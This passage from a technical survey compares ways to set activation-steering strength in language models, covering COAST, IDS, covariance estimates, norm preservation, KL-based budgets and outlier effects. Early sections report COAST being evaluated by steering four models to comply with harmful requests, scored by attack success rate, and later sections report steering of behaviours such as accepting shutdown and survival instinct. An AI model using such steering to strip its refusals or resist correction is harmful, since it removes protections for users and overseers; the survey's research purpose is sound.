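where Σ_f is the average of ffᵀ. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so their method, COAST, replaces Σ_f with the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. This is the second-moment matrix, which is the covariance matrix without the step of subtracting the mean. The team estimated it from 100,000 tokens of web text at each place they steered, after rescaling every activation to length 1.

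COAST minimizes J while holding fixed the activation's length and its cosine similarity with the steering direction. The chosen cosine sets the steering strength. On a globe with the steering direction at the north pole, the points that satisfy both conditions form a line of latitude. COAST first uses an existing method, Slerp, to rotate h to the required latitude by the shortest route. It then slides h along the latitude in the direction that reduces J fastest and restores the original length. The experiments used only one sliding step.

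COAST was tested by using it to make four models comply with harmful requests. The attack success rate, the share of requests that produced a harmful answer, was up to 30% higher with COAST than with Angular Steering, which rotates activations within a fixed plane. At equal success rates, accuracy on general tests was up to 20% higher with COAST than with simply adding a steering vector. COAST slowed text generation by 0.9% to 4.0%.

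Slerp is the more informative comparison. If J weighted every direction equally, Slerp's result would already be the best possible, so the gap between the two methods shows what the second-moment matrix adds. These are averages over all steering strengths, with Slerp first and COAST second:

| Model | Attack success | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67%, 52.13% | 6.60, 6.53 | 65.95%, 65.70% |
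| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68%, 54.76% | 5.67, 5.56 | 60.10%, 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64%, 6.93% | 2.81, 2.80 | 71.41%, 71.39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28%, 19.48% | 2.15, 2.15 | 71.88%, 72.17% |

The matrix adds about two percentage points of attack success in one model and less than half a point or nothing in the others. The accuracy differences are tiny for tests of 100 questions each. Most of COAST's advantage over plain addition must come from what it shares with Slerp.

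Nguyen and colleagues suggest that COAST's single step sometimes overshoots where Slerp is already nearly optimal. The step may also be too small in most directions. If we ignore the two constraints, one step of the size they used undoes about 60% of the change along the direction with the largest second moment, but only 0.6% along a direction with a hundredth of that second moment. COAST as tested may therefore have protected only a few dominant directions, and a version that ran to the true minimum could do better.

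They also report that J predicts damage, with correlations stronger than −0.9 between J and accuracy on six tests in Qwen2.5-14B. But each data point comes from a different steering strength, and stronger steering both raises J and lowers accuracy, so the plain squared length of the push might correlate just as well.

The experiment is also limited because steering could weaken or reverse a feature but not strengthen it. For both Slerp and COAST, the team multiplied the target cosine by the absolute value of each token's existing cosine. This suits removing refusals, but the experiment doesn't show how well COAST adds a concept to text that lacks it.

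COAST and the Mahalanobis distance rank directions in opposite orders. In the two-coordinate example, with a mean of zero, the step (3, 3) along the high-variance diagonal has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2 and a J of 162, while both values are 18 for (3, −3). The Mahalanobis distance makes sense if later layers are adapted to large variation along the diagonal and give it small weights. J makes sense if many features point roughly along the diagonal, so that a push in that direction disturbs all of them. The covariance matrix is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which is true.

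### In-Distribution Steering

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance to set the strength separately for each token and layer. Its method, IDS, applies the largest strength that keeps the activation within the range seen when the model shows the desired behaviour without steering.

IDS first records activations at the last token of prompts where the model does and doesn't show the behaviour. The difference in means gives the steering vector v. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions in which the recorded activations vary most, and IDS keeps enough of them to account for 40% of the variance. Within this smaller space it computes the mean and covariance of the examples that show the behaviour, and the Mahalanobis distance ε that 95% of them fall within. When the model runs, IDS chooses the largest α for which

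d(h + αv)² ≤ ε²

This is a quadratic inequality in α, so the quadratic formula gives the answer. If no α brings the activation within ε, IDS uses the α that brings it closest. IDS steers only in layers where v separates the two groups of examples well.

In the two-coordinate example, the limit depends on direction. If the data are normal, 95% of points lie within a Mahalanobis distance of 2.45 from the centre. Starting at the centre, IDS would allow an α of 5.2 along v = (1, 1) but only 1.7 along v = (1, −1), though the two vectors are equally long. Oddly, IDS pushes a token at the centre to the edge of this region even though the token already looks typical of the behaviour.

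Vogels and colleagues compared IDS with two fixed strengths and with MERA, which uses a classifier to adapt the strength but doesn't check whether the activation stays in range. Their score is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrects. If steering makes things worse, the score is instead minus the share of good answers it spoils. The table gives averages over six models and three sets of open-ended questions.

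| Method | Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| IDS | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

IDS steers much better than the fixed strengths here, though its output is slightly less fluent. But some of the advantage may come from stronger steering. In Gemma-2-2B, a fixed strength of 1 gave an average strength of 0.08 over all layers and tokens, while IDS averaged 0.12 on refusal, 0.21 on hallucination and 0.33 on short-sighted choices. The advantage of IDS grew in the same order, with scores of 0.92 against 0.93 on refusal, 0.33 against 0.27 on hallucination and 0.22 against 0.02 on short-sighted choices. A fixed strength of 1.5 also reached 0.22 on short-sighted choices, but it scored only 0.69 on refusal. So a well-chosen fixed strength could match IDS on either of these two tasks, but none of those tested matched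 it on both. IDS gave a workable strength for each task with the same settings throughout, as a good unit should.

IDS uses only part of the covariance, though. Its results were best when PCA kept 30% to 42% of the variance, and got worse when it kept more. Vogels and colleagues attribute this to distances becoming unreliable in many dimensions. Because PCA discards the rest of the variance, IDS doesn't check the directions that hold it, and steering can push activations out of their normal range there without being detected. If v lies mostly in those directions, the formula will even allow a very large α, because the part of v that PCA keeps is short.

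### Using covariance to choose the direction

Second moments have helped more in choosing the steering direction than in setting its strength. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* takes the difference between a concept's average activation and the average over all concepts, then keeps only the part in directions where the target concept's activations vary more than those of the other concepts. On AxBench, a benchmark of many varied concepts, this scored 75% to 151% higher than the ordinary difference in means in three models.

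This filtering helps when the examples are skewed towards certain topics. When the researchers deliberately drew about 90% of the examples from one group of topics, the score without filtering fell from 0.565 to 0.306, because the vector pointed mostly towards the topic (a cosine of 0.849). With filtering, the cosine was 0.071 and the score was 0.543.

The same filtering may suppress outliers. The method averages activations over all tokens of a prompt, so prompts of different lengths dilute a massive activation by different amounts, which creates variation along its coordinates. This variation appears for every concept, so the subtraction should remove most of it. But the method doesn't use the covariance to set the steering strength, which is still a fraction of each token's norm.

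### Whether to preserve the norm

COAST and Slerp keep the norm of each activation fixed, on the theory that concepts depend on the activation's direction and that changing its norm disrupts the model. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* tested both ideas in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters by steering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity at a layer three quarters of the way through each model.

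The results supported the first idea. Classifiers given only the direction of an activation recognized these concepts about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only the norm did little better than chance.

To test the second idea, the researchers gave every token's activation the same cosine, γ, with the steering direction in two ways. One method added enough of the steering vector to reach γ and let the norm grow. The other produced the same direction but kept the original norm. At high γ, the norm-preserving method had much higher perplexity and lost more general knowledge. At γ = 0.7, making the norm-preserving method's activations 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the measures of steering success by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

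The reason may be geometric. Suppose a token's activation starts out perpendicular to the steering direction. Adding enough of the vector to reach γ = 0.7 makes the activation 40% longer and leaves its original content intact. Preserving the norm instead shrinks that content to 71% of its former size, or to 86% if the result is then lengthened by 20%. This makes it smaller relative to what later blocks add to the residual stream. The researchers offer a similar explanation, that a longer vector has more room for information other than the concept.

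In the common case where a fixed vector is added to every token, rescaling the result to its original norm hardly changed behaviour. The finding therefore matters mainly for methods that force every token to a high cosine. It's also incomplete, since 20% was the largest increase tested and the best value may be higher. It may not apply to COAST, which edits activations just after a normalization step instead of in the residual stream.

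Steering strength is better reported as two numbers, the angle and the change in norm, because a single coefficient changes both by amounts that differ between tokens.

### How extreme activations distort the covariance

A covariance matrix consists of averages of squares and products, so extreme activations distort it just as they distort σ. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) found that a single coordinate accounted for 59% of the variance in a Qwen model and 32% in a Llama model, but only 1.4% in OLMo-3. The paper attributes the large shares to massive activations, although it measured them at a content token, where the coordinates behave more like outlier dimensions.

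The distortion spoiled one of the paper's own controls, a common check that compares a direction of interest with random directions drawn to match the covariance of the activations. In the Qwen and Llama models, nearly all of these random directions lined up with the dominant coordinate, so they were barely random, and there was no sign that the check had failed.

For steering, the worst consequence is that an edit can make an activation look more normal by Mahalanobis distance and still ruin the model. Zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, for example, sent its perplexity to infinity. Suppose that, among 1,000 tokens from this model, only the first has a massive activation, with a value of 2,622 at a coordinate where the others are near zero. The standard deviation of that coordinate is about 83, so the first token lies about 32 standard deviations from the mean. Setting its value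 to zero would move it almost exactly to the mean, which would make the activation look far more normal by this measure.

Ordinary tokens have the opposite problem. If their own standard deviation at that coordinate is 0.5, a push of 10 moves them by 20 standard deviations. Measured with the pooled covariance, the same push is only 0.12 standard deviations. Whitening makes a push look small along any high-variance direction, even if the variance only reflects a constant that some tokens have and others lack.

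Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, give another reason not to assume that changes along these directions do little harm. They argue that massive activations push a model's internal states away from the boundaries where its behaviour changes abruptly. As language models were pretrained, their massive activations grew closely in step with their accuracy under perturbations to the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. If massive activations stabilize the model, an edit that weakens them could make it more fragile. However, the evidence is a correlation, and the researchers tested perturbed inputs, not steering.

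COAST largely avoids this problem in two ways. It penalizes movement along directions with a large second moment, so a massive activation increases the penalty for changing its coordinate. It also rescales every activation to length 1 before computing the matrix, so a first token gets no more weight than any other token. Rescaling doesn't help with an outlier dimension, which is large at nearly every token and can still dominate the matrix. In that case, COAST's single step would protect little besides the outlier dimension.

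IDS instead samples only the last token of each prompt, which excludes most massive activations but, again, not outlier dimensions. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, so in a model like the Qwen model above, a single coordinate could account for all of the 40% of variance that IDS retains. The distance would then be almost unaffected by the concept that the user wants to steer.

### Robust estimates of the covariance

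One possible remedy is to estimate the matrix robustly. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) studies a method called median-of-means, which splits the sample into blocks, computes a second-moment matrix for each, and combines these into their geometric median, the weighted average with the smallest total distance to them. A few extreme samples can distort only a few blocks, so they don't move the median much. The paper proves that this works for heavy-tailed data as long as the average fourth power of the data is finite.

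They used the matrices to fit a linear model of how activations change from layer to layer, not for steering. With 24 blocks, the robust and ordinary estimates generally gave results within 2% of each other across eight combinations of model, layer and method. This is mainly because the matrices described transformed activations, and the transformation had already removed most of the heavy tails. In GPT-2 small, the excess kurtosis of the transformed data was only 0.19.

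The robust version, median-of-means, helped in one case, layer 18 of Qwen3-8B-Base, where the excess kurtosis was 50.7. Its error fell faster than the ordinary estimate's as the sample grew. At the fitted rates, halving the error would take about 7 times as much data with median-of-means and 11 times as much with the ordinary estimate. The gain is modest, but it occurred where the theory predicts one. Raw activations may have heavier tails than most of Dhor and Chen's cases, so steering methods that compute Σ from them could gain more.

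Median-of-means solves only part of the problem. It protects against drawing too many extreme samples by chance, but massive activations occur regularly. If one token in 1,000 is a first token, every block of 4,000 tokens will contain about four, so every block's matrix, and therefore the median, will be inflated by about the same amount. Leaving sink tokens out of the sample removes this inflation. Discarding the most distant points, as trimming does in one dimension, could also remove it, but neither approach would shrink an outlier dimension that varies at nearly every token.

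Even a perfect estimate of Σ may describe the activations too simply, because it treats them as a single cloud shaped like a stretched ball. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) find evidence that the activations lie on curved surfaces. They trained small networks to learn the shape of the activations for several concepts, then compared the distance between pairs of points along the learned surface with the straight-line distance. The two distances often differed a lot, and the size of the difference varied by concept. Steering along a curve worked better than steering in a straight line in the two small models they tested.

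Another approach bases its geometry on the model's output instead of the spread of its activations. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) derives its steering path from the function that turns the final activation into next-token probabilities. In its experiments, this path changed the probabilities for unrelated concepts less than straight-line steering did, as measured by KL divergence. Because this approach uses the effect on the output directly, it doesn't have to assume that changes along high-variance directions disturb the model little, as whitening does, or a lot, as COAST does.

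## The case for setting strength by its measured effects

Most of the units discussed so far come from activations recorded without steering. Another view is that such statistics can only suggest which strengths to try, and that the user should choose the strength by steering the model and measuring its behavior.

Setting strength by its measured effects is attractive for models with outlier dimensions. Such a dimension can make σ misleadingly large, and we can detect this from the model's output but not from a sample of activations. If later layers make little use of a dimension, a push along it will hardly change the output, however much that dimension varies.

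### What theory predicts as the strength grows

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Magamed Taimeskhanov, Samuel Vaiter and Damien Garreau work out how a model's predictions change as α increases. They start with a very simple model that has no attention or normalization. It keeps one vector per context and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every next token. Its vocabulary is divided into separate groups of tokens, one for each concept, and each context contains tokens from only one group. A token is more likely after contexts from its own group than after others, and the model has learned the correct probabilities exactly.

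With a difference-in-means vector, the effect of steering then depends on one number per token, its log-odds M. This is the average logarithm of the token's probability after contexts with the concept, minus the same average after contexts without it. Garreau's slides for a talk on *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* give a formula for the steered probability of a token z, which we can rearrange as

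p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

Steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM) and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, the next word might be "happy", "glad" or "table", with log-odds of 2, 1 and 0 for the concept of joy.

| α | "happy" | "glad" | "table" | Joyful words together | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 20% | 0 |
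| 1 | 23% | 26% | 51% | 49% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 59% | 24% | 17% | 83% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 84% | 13% | 3% | 97% | 2.43 |
| 5 | 98% | 2% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 5.78 |

As α increases, "glad" becomes more likely and then less likely, even though it fits the concept. The researchers call this a bump and prove that it happens to every token except those with the highest or lowest log-odds. A token's probability rises only while its log-odds exceed the average over the steered predictions, and that average rises with α. Tokens unrelated to the concept peak at lower strengths than related ones, so there can be a useful range of α where the concept is strong but several words are still likely.

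The probability of the concept as a whole follows an S-shaped curve. Cross-entropy, the measure of damage, starts out as a parabola:

rise in cross-entropy ≈ ½α² · Var(M)

where Var(M) is the variance of the log-odds over the model's own next-token predictions. Doubling a small α therefore quadruples the damage. The formula holds only near zero. In the example it gives 0.58 at α = 2, when the true rise is 1.03. Going from α = 2 to α = 3 adds 14 percentage points to the joyful words but more than doubles the damage.

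Real transformers behave differently at very high strengths because they normalize the final activation. Once the steering vector is much longer than everything else in the residual stream, normalization removes its length and leaves only its direction. The model then makes nearly the same prediction for every prompt, so cross-entropy levels off. A flat curve at high α is therefore no evidence that the model still works well under steering.

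The team checked these predictions on eleven language models, with up to several billion parameters, and twelve concepts, such as joy, evil and mathematics. At each strength, another model judged whether the concept was present in 32 completions of each of 12 prompts. The team also measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. The predicted bumps appeared, and cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero strength and flat at extreme strengths. The concept curves were mostly S-shaped, except in cases where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

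The theory describes the shape of the curves well, but it doesn't give a value of α for a real model. The peak of each bump also depends on the context, which suggests that no single α is best for every prompt.

The researchers draw a two-step rule from the theory, though their experiments test the curves and not the rule. The user first finds the largest α before the output clearly degenerates, for example because nearly all the probability falls on a few tokens. The user then searches between zero and that value for the α that makes the concept most present while keeping the damage, such as the rise in cross-entropy, below a chosen limit.

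### A test of strengths chosen under a budget

Deepanshu Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026) tests a rule much like the second step. Raj steered Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and measured seven behaviours. These were sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), refusal, hallucination, accepting correction or shutdown, a survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and cooperation with other AI systems. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour being tested. The behaviour score was the probability the model gave that answer, divided by the total probability it gave both answers.

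For each model and behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering moved this score most. The candidates for α were 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 in either direction, in units of the layer's average contrast. Raj tested each candidate on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), and computed a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on each. A candidate passed if the lower ends of all three intervals stayed within a set limit on lost accuracy, which was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then selected the passing candidate with the largest behavioural gain, or zero if none produced a gain.

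Raj then tested these settings, unchanged, on new questions. A setting passed if its behavioural gain was still reliably above zero and its accuracy on all three tests still within the budget. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions gave 56 settings for each budget.

| Budget | Nonzero settings | Survived | Share of nonzero settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
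| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

With an accuracy budget of 1 point, nearly all the settings that failed did so because they lost too much accuracy. Of the 24 nonzero settings, 23 kept their behavioural effect, but only 9 stayed within the budget. The behavioural gains carried over to new questions. Across the 109 distinct nonzero settings, they averaged 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.945.

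Many of the failures at 1 point may be due to chance, as Raj acknowledges. If steering corrects 2% of the model's answers and spoils another 2%, the true loss is zero. But with 1,500 questions, the lower end of the interval is typically about one point below zero, so a harmless setting would fail about half the time. Selection raises the failure rate further, because the rule favours strong settings that passed the first test partly by luck. The 37.5% is therefore better evidence that tests of this size can't enforce a 1-point budget than that most of these settings did real harm.

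Raj's other tests, which were not used to choose α, are more concerning. At the 3-point budget, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63% on average, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points. The GSM8K result is imprecise for any single setting, since Raj used only 64 problems and only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear loss. But the average loss is more than three times the budget that these settings had met on different tests.

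The loss of language-modelling quality closely tracked η, the length of the push relative to the typical activation norm. The rank correlation was 0.819 over all settings and ranged from 0.56 to 0.91 within individual models. For mathematics it was 0.57. This is good evidence that users can estimate roughly where damage will begin from a unit based on the norm, which they need to do before starting a search.

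The frozen settings were less dependable on new kinds of input. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions on one subject and tested them on another, keeping the same layer and strength. In the nine cases with a clear effect on the original subject, the median case kept 46.5% of that effect on the new subject. The hallucination vectors did better, shifting answers on TruthfulQA in the intended direction in seven of eight cases.

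Raj also had the models write free answers, which another model scored from 0 to 4 for the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steered against | Not steered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination slightly increased it. In Llama 3.1, some steered answers to the refusal and hallucination prompts never ended, a failure that two-choice questions can't reveal. A user who wants to control written answers therefore needs to choose α by measuring its effect on them.

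### Comparing vectors that disturb the model equally

Any strong intervention may change a behaviour score just by disrupting the model. The usual check is to steer with random vectors of the same length. This test can be too easy to pass, because a random vector may hardly affect the output, as the ITI results showed.

Raj therefore compared the real vectors with random ones that disturb the model about equally. For each of the 109 settings, Raj drew 20 random directions and tried to adjust the strength of each until it changed next-token predictions as much as the real vector did, measured by KL divergence on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours. This produced a match within 10% for 94.7% of the random directions. The real vectors improved the behaviour score by 0.08 to 0.17 on average, depending on the model, while the matched random ones improved it by no more than 0.014, so disruption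 alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The idea comes from *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), a procedure for testing whether a steering effect is specific to its concept. The user first fixes a set of neutral prompts and a target KL divergence. A search then finds the coefficient that reaches the target for each vector, real or random, without using the behaviour score. This prevents the user from tuning the real vector more carefully than the random ones.

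The researchers applied it to a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, with a KL divergence of about 0.1 over 16 generated tokens. Random directions produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real vector produced 73%, and those at about 0.9 produced 97%. Reversing the real vector reversed the effect. The direction matters, but many other directions would have worked nearly as well.

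Luo and colleagues' 26.5% looks inconsistent with Raj's near-zero result. The results may differ because Luo and colleagues steered mainly in one direction, while Raj averaged over steering towards and away from each behaviour. If any disturbance makes a model less sycophantic, that effect counts as a success when the goal is less sycophancy and as a failure when the goal is more, so the two cancel in Raj's average. This explanation is uncertain because the studies also used different models, scores and amounts of disturbance.

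Both studies also tested control vectors made by randomly reversing the order of the two examples in each pair before averaging their differences. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of these vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, so those still contained much of the concept. This may be why Raj's real vectors clearly beat the reversed-pair vectors in only 72.5% of settings, but clearly beat random vectors of equal length in about 96%.

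A fixed KL divergence makes vectors comparable, but it doesn't show how the predictions changed. Luo and colleagues warn that it identifies only one operating point and can't be used to predict the effect of steering more strongly. The KL divergence also depends on which neutral prompts the user chooses and how many tokens they count. When Luo and colleagues repeated the test with new data, the vector moved the score as intended in Qwen3-14B but not in DeepSeek-V2-Lite or Gemma-3-27B, and answer accuracy didn't reliably improve in any of the three.

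### Calculating the disturbance in advance

For small pushes, a user can estimate the KL divergence from the model's weights and current activation instead of searching for it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive the formula

KL ≈ ½α² · vᵀGv, with G = JᵀHJ

The matrix J describes how a small push at the steered layer changes the final activation, and H describes how changes in the final activation alter the next-token probabilities. H is an example of Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive a distribution is to its parameters. If the steered layer is the last one, vᵀGv is the variance of the changes that v makes to the token scores, which is Var(M) in the simple model above.

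Solving for α turns a KL budget κ into a strength:

α = √(2κ / vᵀGv)

With a budget of 0.1, a vector with vᵀGv = 0.05 gets α = 2, and one with vᵀGv = 5 gets α = 0.2. Two vectors of the same length can easily differ this much in vᵀGv. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found that sensitivity fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred principal directions of G.

The Mahalanobis distance and COAST treat high-variance directions in opposite ways. This approach could resolve that conflict because G depends on what the later layers do with a direction, regardless of its variance. G also needs no calibration sample, so massive activations at other tokens can't inflate the unit through pooling.

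FishBack itself uses G to look for the direction that achieves a given change in a concept with the least KL divergence. The tests covered three verb endings, such as changing "run" to "runs", and compared methods at the same probability of the target form. On unrelated tokens, steering with the ordinary difference in means caused a median of 1.4 times as much KL divergence as FishBack in GPT-2 Small, 2.2 times in Llama-3-8B and 1.8 times in Qwen3-8B.

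Replacing G with a matrix that treats all directions alike, while keeping the rest of the procedure the same, caused 1.3, 1.8 and 2.5 times as much KL divergence in the three models. The results for the two larger models cover early and middle layers. In the deepest layer tested in each, G's advantage was no longer significant. Verb endings are also an easy case, because the tokens that should change are known in advance, which isn't true of honesty or politeness.

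In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same measure as a penalty. Their method adds a separate vector at each output position, just before the model computes its token scores, and adjusts these vectors to raise a reward while keeping the estimated KL divergence low. The method reached the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task. Steering at this last step avoids calculating J, but the method must generate and score several answers for every prompt before it returns one.

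The formula's main weakness is that it holds only for small pushes, as Entesari and colleagues stress for their own version. It could fail badly for massive activations, since LLaMA2-7B tolerates small changes to them but not their removal. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) instead analyses how large the KL divergence can become for a push of a given length. This is more useful to someone who needs a guarantee, because the formula's estimate may be too low.

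### Setting the strength token by token

If the best α depends on the context, one can choose a new α for every token. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, did this after finding that simpler schedules suited some properties and not others. They steered Mistral 7B towards different languages, safer or less safe answers, and more or less formal writing. Steering only the first token often failed. In one example, the model was steered towards Italian and asked in English to name two types of desert biomes. It began with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued in English, producing "Due to the arid climate". A fixed α of 1 gave a proper Italian answer, while an α of 4 gave nonsense made of Italian words.

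Their own method sets α at each step from the change that steering makes to the next-token probabilities. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) uses a simplified version. At every token, it tries a list of strengths and keeps the largest one that holds the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions below a threshold. This directly limits how much steering changes each prediction, but requires extra computation for every candidate strength at every token.

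Other rules set the strength from the activation instead of the output. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) includes a rule that leaves a token unchanged if its projection ρ on the steering direction is above a boundary m, and otherwise shifts the projection by 2α(m − ρ). With m = 4 and α = 1, a projection of 1 becomes 7, a projection of 3.8 becomes 4.2, and a projection of 5 stays the same. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) also steers strongly only where it detects unwanted behaviour. These rules take less compute than measuring KL divergence at every token, but they again depend on activation statistics. Under the first rule, a sink token with a very low projection would get a very large push, unless the user steers only the generated tokens.

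In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) learned the token strengths from prompting. They compared activations with and without an instruction such as "be sycophantic" and found that the instruction changed some tokens' activations strongly and others barely at all. They trained a small function to predict the right strength from each token's activation. To compare methods, they adjusted each method's overall strength until all methods' answers were equally coherent, and a judge scored how strongly the answers showed three personality traits. When they steered one layer, per-token strengths raised the trait score above that of a constant strength trained in the same way, from 79 to 91 in Llama-3.2-3B, from 89 to 99 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72 to 83 in Qwen2.5-7B. When they steered all layers, constant strengths did about as well.

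A much simpler schedule may be enough for some behaviours. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting there, and then let the model continue without steering. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept most of the control that steering every token gave, while preserving more of the model's ability. In OLMo 3 7B, two adaptive rules sometimes gave stronger control but were not consistently better on both control and ability.

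This seems to contradict the "Due" example. The results may differ because the two studies steered different parts of the model at different strengths, but the behaviour being steered may matter too. A response that begins with "Sorry" tends to continue as a refusal, whereas "Due" fits either language. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu and Zhu also found that early steering could control the format of a final answer after long reasoning.

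### Costs and limits of measuring effects

Measuring effects takes far more computation than calculating σ. For one behaviour in one model, Raj's rule required testing eight nonzero coefficients on 4,418 capability questions, or about 35,000 evaluations, in addition to the search for a layer. The user has to repeat much of this for every new vector, while a σ or norm needs only one run through the calibration texts. FishBack needs a few hundred partial runs of an 8-billion-parameter model for each case, which is reasonable in research but slow for a system that answers users.

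A sweep also detects damage only in the behaviors it tests. The mathematics loss in Raj's study is one example. Luo and colleagues found another when they tested their vectors on questions where the user had stated either a wrong or a right answer. In two models, each scored in two ways, steering always raised the score when the user was wrong. In three of the four cases, it also lowered the score when the user was right, which suggests that the model had become more contrary rather than more truthful. Someone who tested only questions where the user was wrong would have missed this drop and chosen a strength that looked successful.

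Averages can hide failures even within one test. In Luo and colleagues' first experiment, steering raised the average score over 128 questions by 4.23, but it lowered the score on seven of them by at least 1.5. A limit on average KL divergence has the same weakness, since steering can stay within the limit while badly disturbing a few answers if most of the others hardly change.

The budget is also a matter of judgement. Raj allowed a loss of 1 to 5 percentage points, while Zhu and Zhu accepted any strength that kept at least 80% of the model's original capability score. A model that scores 60% could fall to 48% under Zhu and Zhu's rule. Two users with the same vector and measurements could therefore choose very different strengths by correctly following different rules.

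These objections don't favour replacing measurement with activation statistics, because a strength of 2σ chosen without testing also has unknown effects on mathematics. But they do show why the unit matters even when effects are measured. The search has to start from a list of strengths, and an outlier can make every strength on it too large. If a massive activation inflates σ from 1 to 32, a search from 0.5σ to 2σ tries pushes of 16 to 64 times the ordinary spread. Every candidate may fail, and the user would conclude that the model can't be steered safely when a push a tenth as large might have worked. A coarse list can also miss workable strengths, even with a sound unit. At the 1-point budget, Raj's rule set the strength to zero in 32 of 56 settings, but the smallest alternative was half a contrast, so weaker steering might have passed in some of them.

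## Do outliers distort the standard deviation along a steering direction?

Outliers can inflate σ many times over, but only if the steering vector has a component in the outlier's coordinate and the value of that coordinate varies a lot between tokens in the calibration sample. Two studies of the same model can therefore disagree about how badly outliers affect σ because they sampled different tokens.

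### Where an outlier enters the formula

For a steering vector v of length 1, a projection's deviation from the mean is the sum of vᵢ(hᵢ − μᵢ) over all coordinates. Squaring that sum gives one product for every pair of coordinates. Averaging the products over the sample turns them into covariances, which gives the formula already used with the full covariance matrix:

σ² = vᵀΣv

Now separate the outlier's coordinate, k, from the rest. If r is the part of the projection that comes from all the other coordinates, then

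σ² = v_k² · Var(h_k) + 2v_k · Cov(h_k, r) + Var(r)

Every term that contains the outlier h_k also contains v_k, so if v_k is zero, the outlier has no effect on σ, however large it is. Otherwise the outlier's variance counts in proportion to v_k², so halving v_k cuts its contribution to a quarter.

If coordinate k has a massive activation of value C on a fraction ε of the tokens and is near zero on the rest, then Var(h_k) is about ε(1 − ε)C².

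### A worked example

LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 coordinates, so each component of a length-1 vector with equal components is 1/64. A steering vector with no special relation to the outlier should have a component of roughly this size in the outlier's coordinate. The largest massive activation averages 2,557. In 2024, Sun and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 across texts at ordinary positions, so 0.5 is a reasonable value for the ordinary σ.

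Suppose the first token of each text has the value 2,557 and nothing else is unusual. Its projection is 2,557/64, or about 40, which is 80 ordinary standard deviations away from the other tokens. For texts of n tokens, the standard deviation over all tokens is

σ = √(0.5² + 40² · (1/n) · (1 − 1/n))

The table compares this with the robust measures. The ordinary projections are assumed to be normal, and each measure is rescaled to match σ on normal data. The correct value in every cell is 0.50.

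| Measure | 20-token texts | 1,000-token texts | 4,096-token texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 8.7 | 1.36 | 0.80 |
| MAD | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trimmed, 10% from each end | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trimmed, 1% from each end | 8.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation without the first token | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Outliers make the standard deviation about 17 times too large for 20-token texts, 2.7 times for 1,000-token texts and 1.6 times for 4,096-token texts. Trimming 1% from each end doesn't correct this for the short texts because 5% of their tokens are extreme, all at the same end.

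With α = 15, ITI's usual setting, the inflated σ from the short texts would give a push of length 131, about four times the norm of an ordinary token in this example (32). The correct σ would give a push of length 7.5, about a quarter of that norm.

Longer texts help only slowly. A text would need about 30,000 tokens to bring the error below 10%, and LLaMA2-7B accepts only 4,096.

A smaller component in the outlier's coordinate also reduces the error, but with 20-token texts the component must be less than about 0.0004, a fortieth of the typical 1/64, to keep the error below 10%. A steering vector can therefore be affected even if it doesn't point towards the outlier.

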